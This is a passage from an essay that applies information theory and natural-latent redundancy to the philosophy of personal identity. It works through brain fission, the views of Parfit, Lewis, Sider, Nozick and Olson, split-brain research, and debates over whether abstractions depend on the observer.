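| Both with Righty | That life and Righty's year since | 13,650 bits |
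| All four, as separate observables | None | – |

Information about the shared past is more redundant after the operation. Recovering it used to require Vera, but now either survivor is enough, so the information would remain if one of them died.

The last row follows from the central theorem. Given the shared past, Lefty's interviews are independent of Righty's, so the shared past mediates between them. It therefore determines anything recoverable from each of the four interviews. No redund can contain anything about Lefty's year, because Righty doesn't remember it. But Lefty's two interviews both describe that year, so they still share 3,650 bits given the shared past. A latent must include the year to mediate among all four interviews, but then it is no longer redundant.

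Grouping the interviews can restore a natural latent, as it did for the machine with two arms. If we treat Alice's two interviews as one observable and Bob's two as another, each observable covers the shared past and the year each survivor has lived since. The natural latent over these two observables contains all 17,300 bits. But this latent describes a pair of people, not Vera or either survivor alone.

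The branches also separate gradually. One day after the operation, the shared past accounts for all but 10 bits (0.1%) of each survivor's memories, so it is a good approximate natural latent over all four interviews. After ten years, each survivor has added 36,500 bits of memories, and most of what Alice and Bob learn from Lefty is unrelated to Righty.

Now suppose Alice also kept a recording of an interview with Vera from just before the operation. An interview with Lefty shares 10,000 bits with that recording, but it also shares 10,000 bits with an interview with Righty. By this measure, Lefty is as closely related to Righty as to Vera. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show who came from whom.

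Parfit (1993) says that Vera is psychologically continuous with each survivor, Lefty and Righty, but that the survivors aren't continuous with each other, because a chain of continuity has to run in one direction in time. *Fission, sameness, and survival* objects that, by Parfit's own definitions, the relation that matters in survival also holds across the branches. If so, Lefty would in some sense survive as Righty. In the model, the shared past is consistent with both views, so we need to know the direction of causation to rule one out.

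### Which survivor is Vera?

Suppose Alice is sure that Vera is one of the two survivors and thinks each is equally likely to be her. The identity variable then has an entropy of 1 bit. The four interviews don't reduce this, because both survivors remember Vera's life equally well, and what each has done since is just as likely whichever one is Vera. A brain scan could show who has the left half of Vera's brain, but the halves are alike, so this gives Alice no reason to think Vera went with the left one. If Alice adds "neither" as a third equally likely answer, the entropy rises to about 1.6 bits, and the evidence doesn't reduce that either.

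This symmetry can break if one survivor keeps the old body. Suppose the surgeon leaves the left half of Vera's brain in her head and moves only the right half. If Vera's fingerprints are on file, a print from either survivor shows which of them has her body. The answer to "Who has Vera's body?" is therefore a redund over both survivors. As with Hobbes's two ships, this answer settles "Who is Vera?" only for someone who thinks that people go where their bodies go.

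The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a different case, a machine that scans a person who steps into one box and builds a perfect duplicate in another. The boxes look the same, so each of the two people who wake up thinks, for the same reasons, "I'm the one who walked in." Even if we examined every atom of both, we couldn't learn which of them is right, so the answer keeps its full bit of entropy. But the technicians know the answer, and anyone with a film of the boxes could find out. A film of Vera's operation wouldn't help in the same way, because it would show half of her brain going to each survivor.

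### Is losing your identity as bad as dying?

Philosophers who disagree about fission can all accept these numbers. They dispute how the branches relate to Vera and whether the answer matters.

Parfit claims that Vera's relation to each survivor contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. If it is good enough for Vera that one person inherits her 10,000 bits in the right way, it is still good enough when two people do. The identity variable keeps its bit of entropy because it describes nothing. Parfit later thought that if we want an answer for the sake of neatness, the best one is "neither".

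Parfit compares someone who regards fission as death to a man who hears of a drug that would double his years of life and thinks that taking it would kill him. Vera's extra years are still years of life, though they run side by side instead of one after another. A person could lose their identity by multiplying instead of dying, and he says that treating these as the same is "to confuse nought with two".

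Ordinary language makes this hard to express, because we say that people can remember only their own experiences. Parfit therefore uses the term "q-memory" (quasi-memory) for a memory of an experience that somebody had, caused by that experience in the usual way. If you asked Lefty, "Have you heard this music before?", Lefty could answer that someone heard it, without saying whether it was Lefty or Vera. Likewise, Alice and Bob can recover the shared past from the interviews without first deciding whose past it is.

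An obvious objection is that Vera cares about herself in a way that she doesn't care about other people. In *All the World's a Stage*, Sider (1996) gives this as the reason to look for a theory that keeps identity important. If neither survivor is Vera, her concern for them looks like concern for two strangers who resemble her. Parfit replies that nothing can be missing from her relation to Lefty, because the same relation would have counted as survival if Righty had died on the operating table. The only difference is that there is a second survivor.

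This is a strong reply to the view that fission is as bad as death, but a weaker one to the view that Vera loses *something*. She may have a husband, a job and a house, and the survivors can't both go back to them as if nothing had happened. The philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that, if fission were rare, other people would have to treat the survivors so differently from Vera that neither could be identical to her. But Parfit asked what Vera has reason to want from her own point of view, and from there she may seem to get everything twice.

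Parfit also imagines beings who reproduce by dividing, so that one of them, A, has 16 descendants after four divisions. Suppose A has 10,000 bits of memories, and each new individual keeps a random half of those its predecessor still had. Each of the 16 then has only 625 of A's bits, and two descendants whose lines separated at the first division share only about 39. Parfit distinguishes *connectedness*, the direct links such as memories and intentions, from *continuity*, an unbroken chain of such links. A is continuous with all 16 but barely connected to any of them. Parfit thinks connectedness matters more, and that survival is therefore a matter of degree.

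### Were there two people all along?

David Lewis wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity matters. He thought of a person as a long series of brief stages, just as a road is a series of stretches. According to Gilmore's *Homunculi are people too!*, Lewis defined a person as a "maximal R-interrelated aggregate of person-stages". R is the relation of psychological continuity and connectedness, and "maximal" means that we can't add another stage that has this relation to all the others.

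Vera's early stages are related in this way to both Lefty's later stages and Righty's, but Lefty's later stages aren't related in this way to Righty's. By this definition there are two people, each of whom includes all the early stages and one of the branches, like two roads that run together for a while and then fork. In the model, 13,650 bits describe each person's whole life up to a year after the operation, and the 10,000 shared bits describe the part they lived in common. The question "Which one is Vera?" has no single answer because "Vera" always named two people.

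Parfit gives the best objection in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*. Suppose Lefty dies soon after the operation, while Righty lives for many years. Lefty's stage before the operation has the relation that matters to stages far in the future, but those stages belong to Righty, not Lefty. So the relation that matters again holds without identity.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers that Lefty couldn't have wanted anything different from Righty while they shared one brain. They shared every thought, so neither could have a desire on behalf of only one of them. The closest they could get to wanting to survive was "Let us survive", which could mean either "Let at least one of us survive" or "Let all of us survive". Lewis thinks the weaker desire is the important one, because Righty clearly gets what matters even though the stronger desire fails.

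Lewis supports this with an insurance scheme from a novel by Justin Leiber. The company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. On Lewis's account, making the recording is a case of fission, and the person who dies in the accident never wakes up. If you would still be fairly happy with the policy, you mainly want at least one of the people who share your present stage to survive.

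Sider rejects the idea that what matters to people depends on what they can want. A man in a coma can't want anything, but if someone is going to torture him after he wakes up next year, that is already bad for him. Similarly, it could matter to Lefty that Lefty will die, even if nobody can think that thought separately before the operation.

Sider also finds it incredible that two people were in the room before the operation. If each weighed 150 pounds, we might expect them to weigh 300 pounds together. Lewis can answer that they overlap completely, and that we normally count overlapping people as one, just as we tell a walker to cross "one road" where two roads run together. Sider replies that in the road case we are counting stretches of road rather than roads.

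### "I will be Lefty, and I will be Righty"

Sider's own solution applies the same idea to people. He thinks a person *is* a stage, not the whole series of stages. There was only one stage in the room before the operation, so there was only one person.

This raises the question of how a momentary person can have a past or a future. On Sider's view, "Vera was once a child" means that an earlier stage was a child and that Vera is related to that stage in the right way. Before the operation, Vera can therefore truly say:

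- "I will be Lefty, and I will be Righty."

But she can't truly say:

- "I will be both Lefty and Righty."

The first sentence means that Vera is related to two future stages, possibly different, one of which is Lefty and one Righty. The second requires a single future stage that is both of them. So Vera can have two futures without violating the rules of identity. In the model, each branch records something Vera will do. The identity variable was badly framed because it allowed only one of the two answers to be right.

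John Perry objected to this kind of theory because when I say I will do something, I mean that *I* will do it, not someone else with my name. Sider borrows Lewis's reply to a similar objection about possibilities. The politician Hubert Humphrey could have won the US presidency in 1968. On Lewis's theory, this is true because someone like Humphrey wins in another possible world, but Humphrey himself is still the one who could have won. In the same way, Vera herself will wake up, even though a later stage makes this true.

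Sider admits that the theory has drawbacks. It implies that, strictly speaking, nothing exists at more than one moment. It also implies that a huge number of people have been in Vera's room, because each stage counts as a separate person. He allows that in special cases like this we are counting whole series of stages instead.

### Can another person's existence decide whether you survive?

Robert Nozick thought that identity does depend on rivals. His closest-continuer theory, published in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), requires a continuation to be close enough to the original and closer than any rival. Rips and his colleagues later adapted these two tests for everyday judgements. Lefty and Righty are equally close to Vera, so neither is Vera. If one of them has her old body, that can break the tie.

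In the model, Nozick's identity variable depends on a comparison between the branches, so observing one survivor may not be enough to determine it. Suppose Righty has a 50% chance of dying during the operation, and Alice interviews Lefty without knowing whether Righty survived. Lefty is Vera if Righty died, but not if Righty lived. Alice therefore has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether Lefty is Vera, even if she knows everything about Lefty.

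Many philosophers find this unacceptable. Lefty's brain, body and memories are the same in either case, so it seems that an event in another operating theatre shouldn't determine whether Vera is alive in this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same problem for any theory that rules out branching. Such a theory implies that Vera survives if the surgeon saves half of her brain but dies if the surgeon saves both halves. If copying someone's mental states into another brain also counts as continuity, the copying would end that person's existence without physically harming them.

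Nozick replies that identity over time often works this way. In his example, a few members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who fled Austria in the 1930s, go on meeting in Istanbul. They could reasonably call themselves the Vienna Circle in exile. If they learned that a larger group had been meeting in America, they might have to accept that the larger group was the Circle and that they were only an offshoot. The example is convincing for clubs, but Nozick's critics doubt that people are enough like clubs. Parfit avoids the issue by denying that anything important depends on it.

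### Staying behind with an empty head

Eric Olson holds that people are animals, and that an animal doesn't go wherever its memories go. On his view, moving the upper part of the brain, which is responsible for most mental life, no more moves the person than moving a liver would. If the surgeon takes out both halves and the body stays alive, Vera is the unconscious body left on the table. The two people who then remember her past were never Vera, and her fingerprints identify her correctly in every version of the operation.

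Most people find it hard to believe that Vera stays behind. If she had committed a crime before the operation, the survivors would remember it and might be glad to have got away with it. But on Olson's view neither of them did it, so apparently neither deserves punishment. Olson can reply that responsibility and concern for the future may depend on psychological continuity even though identity doesn't. He would then agree with Parfit that responsibility and concern don't require identity.

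Paul Snowdon adds that the intuition is less secure than it seems. Suppose Vera will die of a tumour unless surgeons replace her brain with a healthy one from a donor. She would lose all her memories and plans, but it isn't obvious that she would die. If she would survive, then people don't always go with their brains.

The view that people are animals doesn't avoid the puzzle of fission, because an animal's body could divide too. *Bodily Identity* argues that if someone cut a body in two and both halves lived, neither half would be identical to the original, but division would still be a better fate than destruction. The essay concludes that bodies can survive without identity, just as Parfit says people can.

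### Worms that regrow from halves

Some species of planarian flatworm reproduce by tearing themselves in two. If you cut a planarian across the middle, the front half grows a new tail and the back half grows a new head. This division is asymmetric because only the front half keeps the old brain. A cut along the worm's length is closer to Vera's operation, since each half keeps one side of the brain and can regrow the other.

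James McConnell and his colleagues reported in 1959 that both halves of a trained worm remembered some of its training after regrowing. Other laboratories had trouble repeating such results. In 2013, Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin used an automated method to reduce the experimenter's influence. They got worms used to feeding in a dish with a rough floor, cut off their heads and waited for new ones to grow. After one short reminder session, these worms began to feed in the rough dish sooner than untrained worms.

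This suggests that something outside the brain can preserve a trace of what a worm has learned. Such a trace would be redundant over the two halves, as Vera's past is redundant over the survivors, though it contains far less. Nobody seems to think we need to find out which half is the original worm.

### What half a human brain can do

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, an operation called hemispherectomy. They may do this even to the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech. A team at Johns Hopkins reviewed 58 children who had the operation between 1968 and 1996. The team was struck by how well the children kept their memory, personality and sense of humour, whichever half they lost.

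This supports the first step in Parfit's argument, that a person can survive with one hemisphere. It doesn't show that a healthy adult brain consists of two equal halves. Many of the children already had one badly damaged hemisphere, so the other may have taken over much of its work before the operation. Patients often have lasting weakness on one side of the body and lose half their field of vision. In the model, then, two real hemispheres would probably recover somewhat different parts of the shared past. Nobody has transplanted a removed hemisphere.

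### Two streams in one head

In another operation for epilepsy, surgeons leave both hemispheres in place but cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects them. Tests of these "split-brain" patients rely on two facts mentioned in Parfit's *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*: each hemisphere receives input from only one half of the visual field, and each controls one arm. If an experimenter flashes the word "key" on the left, only the right hemisphere receives it. Because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, the patient may say they saw nothing while their left hand picks out a key from a group of hidden objects.

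The neuroscientist Roger Sperry, who led the early experiments, thought the operation created "two separate spheres of consciousness". In the model, the word "key" is a new memory that only one branch has. But the branches are much less separate than Vera's survivors. Both hemispheres share a body and hear the same conversations, so most of what one learns the other learns too.

Later work has made Sperry's description less certain. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been surgically cut. Wherever something appeared in their field of vision, both patients could report its presence and location by speaking or by using either hand. But they couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without dividing consciousness. Critics point out that information could still pass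 through deeper parts of the brain, or that one hemisphere could pick up cues from body movements the other controls.

Parfit suggested we could describe split-brain patients as single people with divided minds. To show that this makes sense, he imagined disconnecting his hemispheres at will during a maths exam. Each half works on a different method for the last problem, unaware of what the other is thinking. When he reconnects them, he remembers working out both. In the model, the two branches join again, and any later interview with him recovers the whole of both. Parfit thought we count one person here because the halves soon reunite and share a single body. If they were permanently separated in two bodies, he thought it would be "intolerable to deny that they were different people".

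Research published in 2025 suggests that a small connection might be enough to keep the hemispheres working together. Tyler Santander and colleagues used brain scans to measure how closely activity in the two hemispheres was coordinated. Coordination was much weaker in patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut, but close to normal in a patient who still had about a centimetre of fibres at the back of it. Coordinated activity isn't the same as shared memory or a single consciousness, so we can't infer from this how many people a split brain contains. But if the remaining fibres also carry new memories across, the two branches of the model would hardly separate.

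## Is a variable that observers can recover the same thing as identity?

Alice and Bob can learn everything that Lefty and Righty remember and still disagree about whether either of them is Vera. In ordinary cases too, evidence that someone is the same person differs from what makes them the same person. If a burglar left fingerprints just like Alice's, a court may rightly conclude that Alice is the burglar. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, having those fingerprints isn't what makes her the same person. She could lose all her fingers and still be Alice, and somebody else could have the same prints.

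The Encyclopedia separates the *evidence question* of how we find out who is who from the *persistence question* of what it takes for a person to go on existing. The redundancy condition is about evidence, because it measures how much doubt remains after someone sees one observable. It also takes the list of candidates as given. Before a register can have a single entry for Alice, an official has to decide that the hand on the scanner in 2010 and the hand on it today belong to the same person.

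Statisticians have had a similar dispute about latent variables. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who complained in 1984 that researchers name a latent variable and then treat it as something real beyond the data. On his view, "verbal ability" is only shorthand for the correlation between scores on certain tests. An exact redund fits Everitt's description because each observable determines it by definition. If being the same person involves anything that the observables don't contain, an exact redund can't include it.

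### Butler's charge against memory

Memories seem more closely tied to identity than fingerprints do. But Joseph Butler, an 18th-century English bishop, objected that memory presupposes identity and so can't explain it. In the Encyclopedia's example, Blott seems to remember something that Clott did. People can remember only their own experiences, so this is a real memory only if Blott is Clott. We would have to know whether he is before we could use the memory to find out.

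The interviews with Vera's survivors have the same limitation. If surgeons copied all of Clott's memories into Blott's brain, an interview with Blott would contain the same information as one with Clott. Interviewers can recover what Blott *seems* to remember, but not whether it is a memory in Butler's sense. Replacing memory with quasi-memory avoids the circularity, but only by leaving open who had the original experience.

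Another old objection, which the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made famous, concerns chains of memories. In the Encyclopedia's version, a student pays a fine for overdue library books and still remembers it as a middle-aged lawyer. As an old woman, she remembers being a lawyer but has forgotten the fine and the rest of her youth. If remembering someone's experiences is what makes you that person, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student isn't the old woman. Identity can't fail across a chain when every link holds, but approximate recovery can, because small losses add up, as with the repairs to Theseus's ship.

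The usual repair is to count a chain of overlapping memories as enough for identity. This is a problem for anyone who wants identity to be a redund, because the link between the student and the old woman runs through the lawyer, and nobody could tell from the student and the old woman alone that they are the same person. Similarly, only someone with the photographs in between could follow the paths of the two identical balls.

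### What the theory can leave open

A defender of natural latents can accept all of this. Wentworth and Lorell prove when one observer's latent must be a function of another's, but their theorems don't cover what it takes for a person to survive. In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, Wentworth distinguishes three possible reasons for preferring some concepts: guarantees of translation, the structure of the environment, and the structure of minds. He wants to show that all three lead to the same concepts, but the theorems supply only the guarantees. In the comments, one reader listed what it means for an object to persist through time as an open question.

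The defender can therefore say that the theory explains which concepts observers can share, and leave the nature of identity to philosophers. This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot. Suppose a machine destroys everyone in Alice's town each night and builds an exact copy of each person in the same bed. Every morning, the fingerprints, voices and memories match the register as well as before. The identity variable is still as good a redund, and the neighbours agree completely about who everyone is.

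Someone who thinks the right memories and character are enough for survival will say Alice is still alive, while someone who thinks she is a living body will say she died on the first night. The theory explains the neighbours' agreement equally well in both cases, so Alice can't use it to decide whether to be afraid of going to bed. An identity variable therefore isn't identity itself, even when every observer can recover it without error.

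### A fact that leaves no trace

Butler and Reid thought that a person's identity is a basic fact, which we can't analyse into facts about memories or bodies. Philosophers often call this the *further fact* view, and Swinburne, who believes in souls, defends a modern version of it. The Encyclopedia describes a closely related position, anticriterialism, on which physical and psychological continuity are evidence that someone has persisted, but don't always guarantee it and may not be necessary for it.

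Suppose the further fact F is whether the woman who wakes up is really Alice, and that both answers are equally likely. Suppose also that F leaves no trace in the observables, either separately or together. Then:

I(F; X₁, X₂, …) = 0, and therefore H(F | Xᵢ) = H(F) = 1 bit

No observation reduces uncertainty about F, so F fails redundancy completely. Alice could add F to an otherwise natural latent, but this would raise the redundancy error by 1 bit without improving any prediction. Bob could leave F out and explain the observables just as well, so Alice has no guarantee that his model contains it.

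Believers in souls usually assume that a soul stays with its body. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 99% chance that a body has its usual soul, and that otherwise it could have any of the 8 billion others. In her model, a perfect fingerprint match leaves about 0.41 of the original 33 bits of uncertainty about which soul is present, so that variable is a fairly good approximate redund.

But the 99% comes entirely from Alice's assumption. If Bob assumed instead that souls change bodies at random every night, he would expect exactly the same fingerprints, voices and conversations as Alice does. He could work out Alice's guess about the soul, because it depends only on the body, but he would have no reason to think she was right.

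It follows that nobody can guarantee that observers will share a concept of a fact that left no trace, but there may still be such a fact. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, although presumably no evidence of the number remains, so nobody can be certain what it was.

One could still reasonably argue against souls on the grounds that we shouldn't believe in facts that explain nothing we observe, but this relies on a principle about simplicity that the theorems don't supply. Someone who believes in souls might answer that each of us knows from the inside that we have survived. The duplicating machine in the previous section makes this doubtful, because the copy wakes up with the same feeling of having walked in.

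### Are the hard cases matters of convention?

Butler and Reid took a different view of ships and trees. Reid thought that when every plank of a ship has been replaced, we still call it the same ship for convenience. This is an early form of conventionalism about persistence, the view that whether a thing survives depends at least partly on how people choose to classify it. Some philosophers hold this view about people too.

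Redundancy is not a reliable test of whether a question of identity is a matter of convention. Such a question can have a factual answer even when the observables don't settle it. If nobody watched the two identical balls, a final photograph can't show which ball started on the left, yet one of them did. Observers can also recover a variable that is conventional. Either half of a banknote can show that the note is worth ten pounds, so the value is a redund over the two halves, but it is still a convention.

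A better sign of convention is that more than one answer serves people well even when they have all the relevant evidence. Hobbes's two ships are an example. In the discussion of *Pointing to a Flower*, a reader asked what Wentworth's method would do with the reassembled ship, or with a bacterium that divides. Wentworth answered that more than one boundary would be a local minimum, so there would be several acceptable notions of the object.

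Which notion is useful depends on what someone wants to predict. The old planks keep their internal structure when the collector reassembles them, but the nails may be in new places and the boards in a different order. One notion of the ship leaves out anything that depends on those connections, and the other includes it. Wentworth added that if the reassembly were perfect down to the molecules, the result would unambiguously be the same ship under the method. Many people would probably disagree, since most participants in the survey about the rowboat *Drifter* thought the repaired boat was *Drifter*.

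Another reader thought the program should answer "not applicable" in such cases, because there is no objectively correct answer. Wentworth replied that there could still be an objectively correct *method*, which sometimes gives more than one answer. This suggests a limited conventionalism, in which the world determines a short list of candidates and people choose from it.

This seems right to me for ships, but it is harder to accept for people. If Alice's town judged identity by bodies and Bob's by memories, it would be strange for Vera to survive an operation in one town and die of the same operation in the other. Someone who believes in further facts about identity would say that both towns are guessing at something neither decides. Missing redundancy can't settle this dispute, because both sides expect observations to leave the same cases undecided.

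### Do observers agree only because they are alike?

The limited version of conventionalism assumes that the world supplies the list, but critics reply that observers supply much of it too. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that look at the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first can form the concept "blue". The essay argues that minds that share concepts do so almost entirely because they have similar senses, limits and goals.

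The essay isolates the effect of goals by imagining a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. Two players have the same view and the same limited memory. The first scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and learns the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The second scores points for making a white rim around a black square, and learns "rim" and "middle".

The cameras weaken the theorem less than they seem to, because Wentworth and Lorell don't require Alice and Bob to share every observable. Both cameras record brightness, so the guarantee can cover a chair's position but not its colour. The game isn't a direct counterexample either. If each pixel's starting colour is random, one part of the grid gives no information about another, so the only natural latent is a constant, and "top half" is useful only because of the scoring rule.

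Goals can still matter, because the theorem assumes that Bob's latent explains everything that links the observables. A creature that wants only to avoid cats may not need such a complete explanation, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to its concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that modern neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models with random settings were more alike than trained ones. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data. This makes high similarity scores weaker evidence of a common model of reality. The models may still have common latents, because two systems can represent the same latent, such as a chair's position, in very different ways.

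### One particle in a litre of gas

Martín Soto (2024) challenged Wentworth directly in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. Pressure seems a natural concept to people, who are large and care about large-scale patterns. Soto suggested that it wouldn't be natural to an observer who cared only about the exact position of one particle.

Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still summarise everything useful. Suppose the observer measures a litre of gas now and wants to predict where the particle will be later. A gas molecule collides billions of times a second, and each collision multiplies a small error in its direction by roughly a hundred. An error of a billionth of a degree would grow to about ten degrees in five collisions, or about a billionth of a second. Before long, the particle could be anywhere in the box.

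Soto objected, correctly, that knowing the pressure gives no information about where the particle is. Locating it to the nearest cubic centimetre takes about 10 bits, and the pressure supplies none of them. But once the observer knows where the box is, no other practical measurement of the earlier gas would supply them either. So no rival concept would serve the observer's unusual goal better than pressure does. Wentworth similarly conceded that someone who wants to know only a fine detail of the position has no use for any abstraction.

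The particle also makes a good test for identity. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so picking one out takes about 74 bits. If the molecules are all of one kind, a later snapshot of the air supplies none of these bits, however much the observer cares about that molecule. If the particle is instead a grain of dust in sunlight, anyone who looks can find it, including people with no interest in dust. An observer's interest in something therefore doesn't determine whether it is recoverable.

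However, Soto was right that the senses matter. An observer who could measure every molecule with extremely high precision could follow the particle for longer and would summarize the gas differently. Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses and possibly on their goals, and Wentworth agreed.

### How far a capable mind can go

Wentworth thinks this dependence matters less as minds become more capable. Some goals are like a game in which the players don't learn how to win until late, so the best preparation is to gather information and be ready to use almost any natural abstraction. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they have built cameras that detect it. Soto thought capable observers might therefore end up with similar concepts, but that the important question is how similar, which nobody has measured.

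This argument has a gap, because a mind may not use everything it could learn. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of honeybees, which dance to tell one another where to find nectar. People can learn what the dance means, but it took scientists years of study, and most people never bother. The essay argues that this isn't natural convergence if one side has to set out to understand the other. I think that is a fair objection to the prediction that different minds will form the same concepts by default, but a weaker one to the claim that they could learn to understand each other.

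Wentworth also replied that people switch between many good boundaries depending on the problem, but that not every boundary works, such as one around the north half of a flower. Cells were good candidates for objects before anyone had a microscope, although nobody recognized them as such.

If a flower has a million cells, there are 2^1,000,000 ways to choose some of them, so picking out an arbitrary group takes a million bits. If the only good boundaries are those of the individual cells, the petals and other organs, and the whole flower, picking out one of them takes only about 20 bits. This works only if the list stays short. Wentworth also accepted the flower without one of its cells, which adds only another million boundaries. But if he also accepted the flower without two cells, three cells, and so on, the list would grow towards all 2^1,000,000 groups.

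Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, give a different account of why systems share any concepts. An *Umwelt* is the part of the world a creature can sense and act on. Bees, for instance, see ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues argue that two systems represent things similarly where their senses, tasks and surroundings overlap, and that many of their differences are useful adaptations rather than mistakes. They don't rule out universal concepts. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all detect a solid obstacle, so a bat and a person might both represent the position of a chair.

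They expect less agreement about individuals. They suggest that even two people's visual systems may agree on broad categories such as faces but differ in the fine detail that distinguishes one face from another. The charge of observer-dependence is therefore stronger against "this is Alice" than against "something is standing there", since a bat could avoid flying into Alice without having any concept of who she is.
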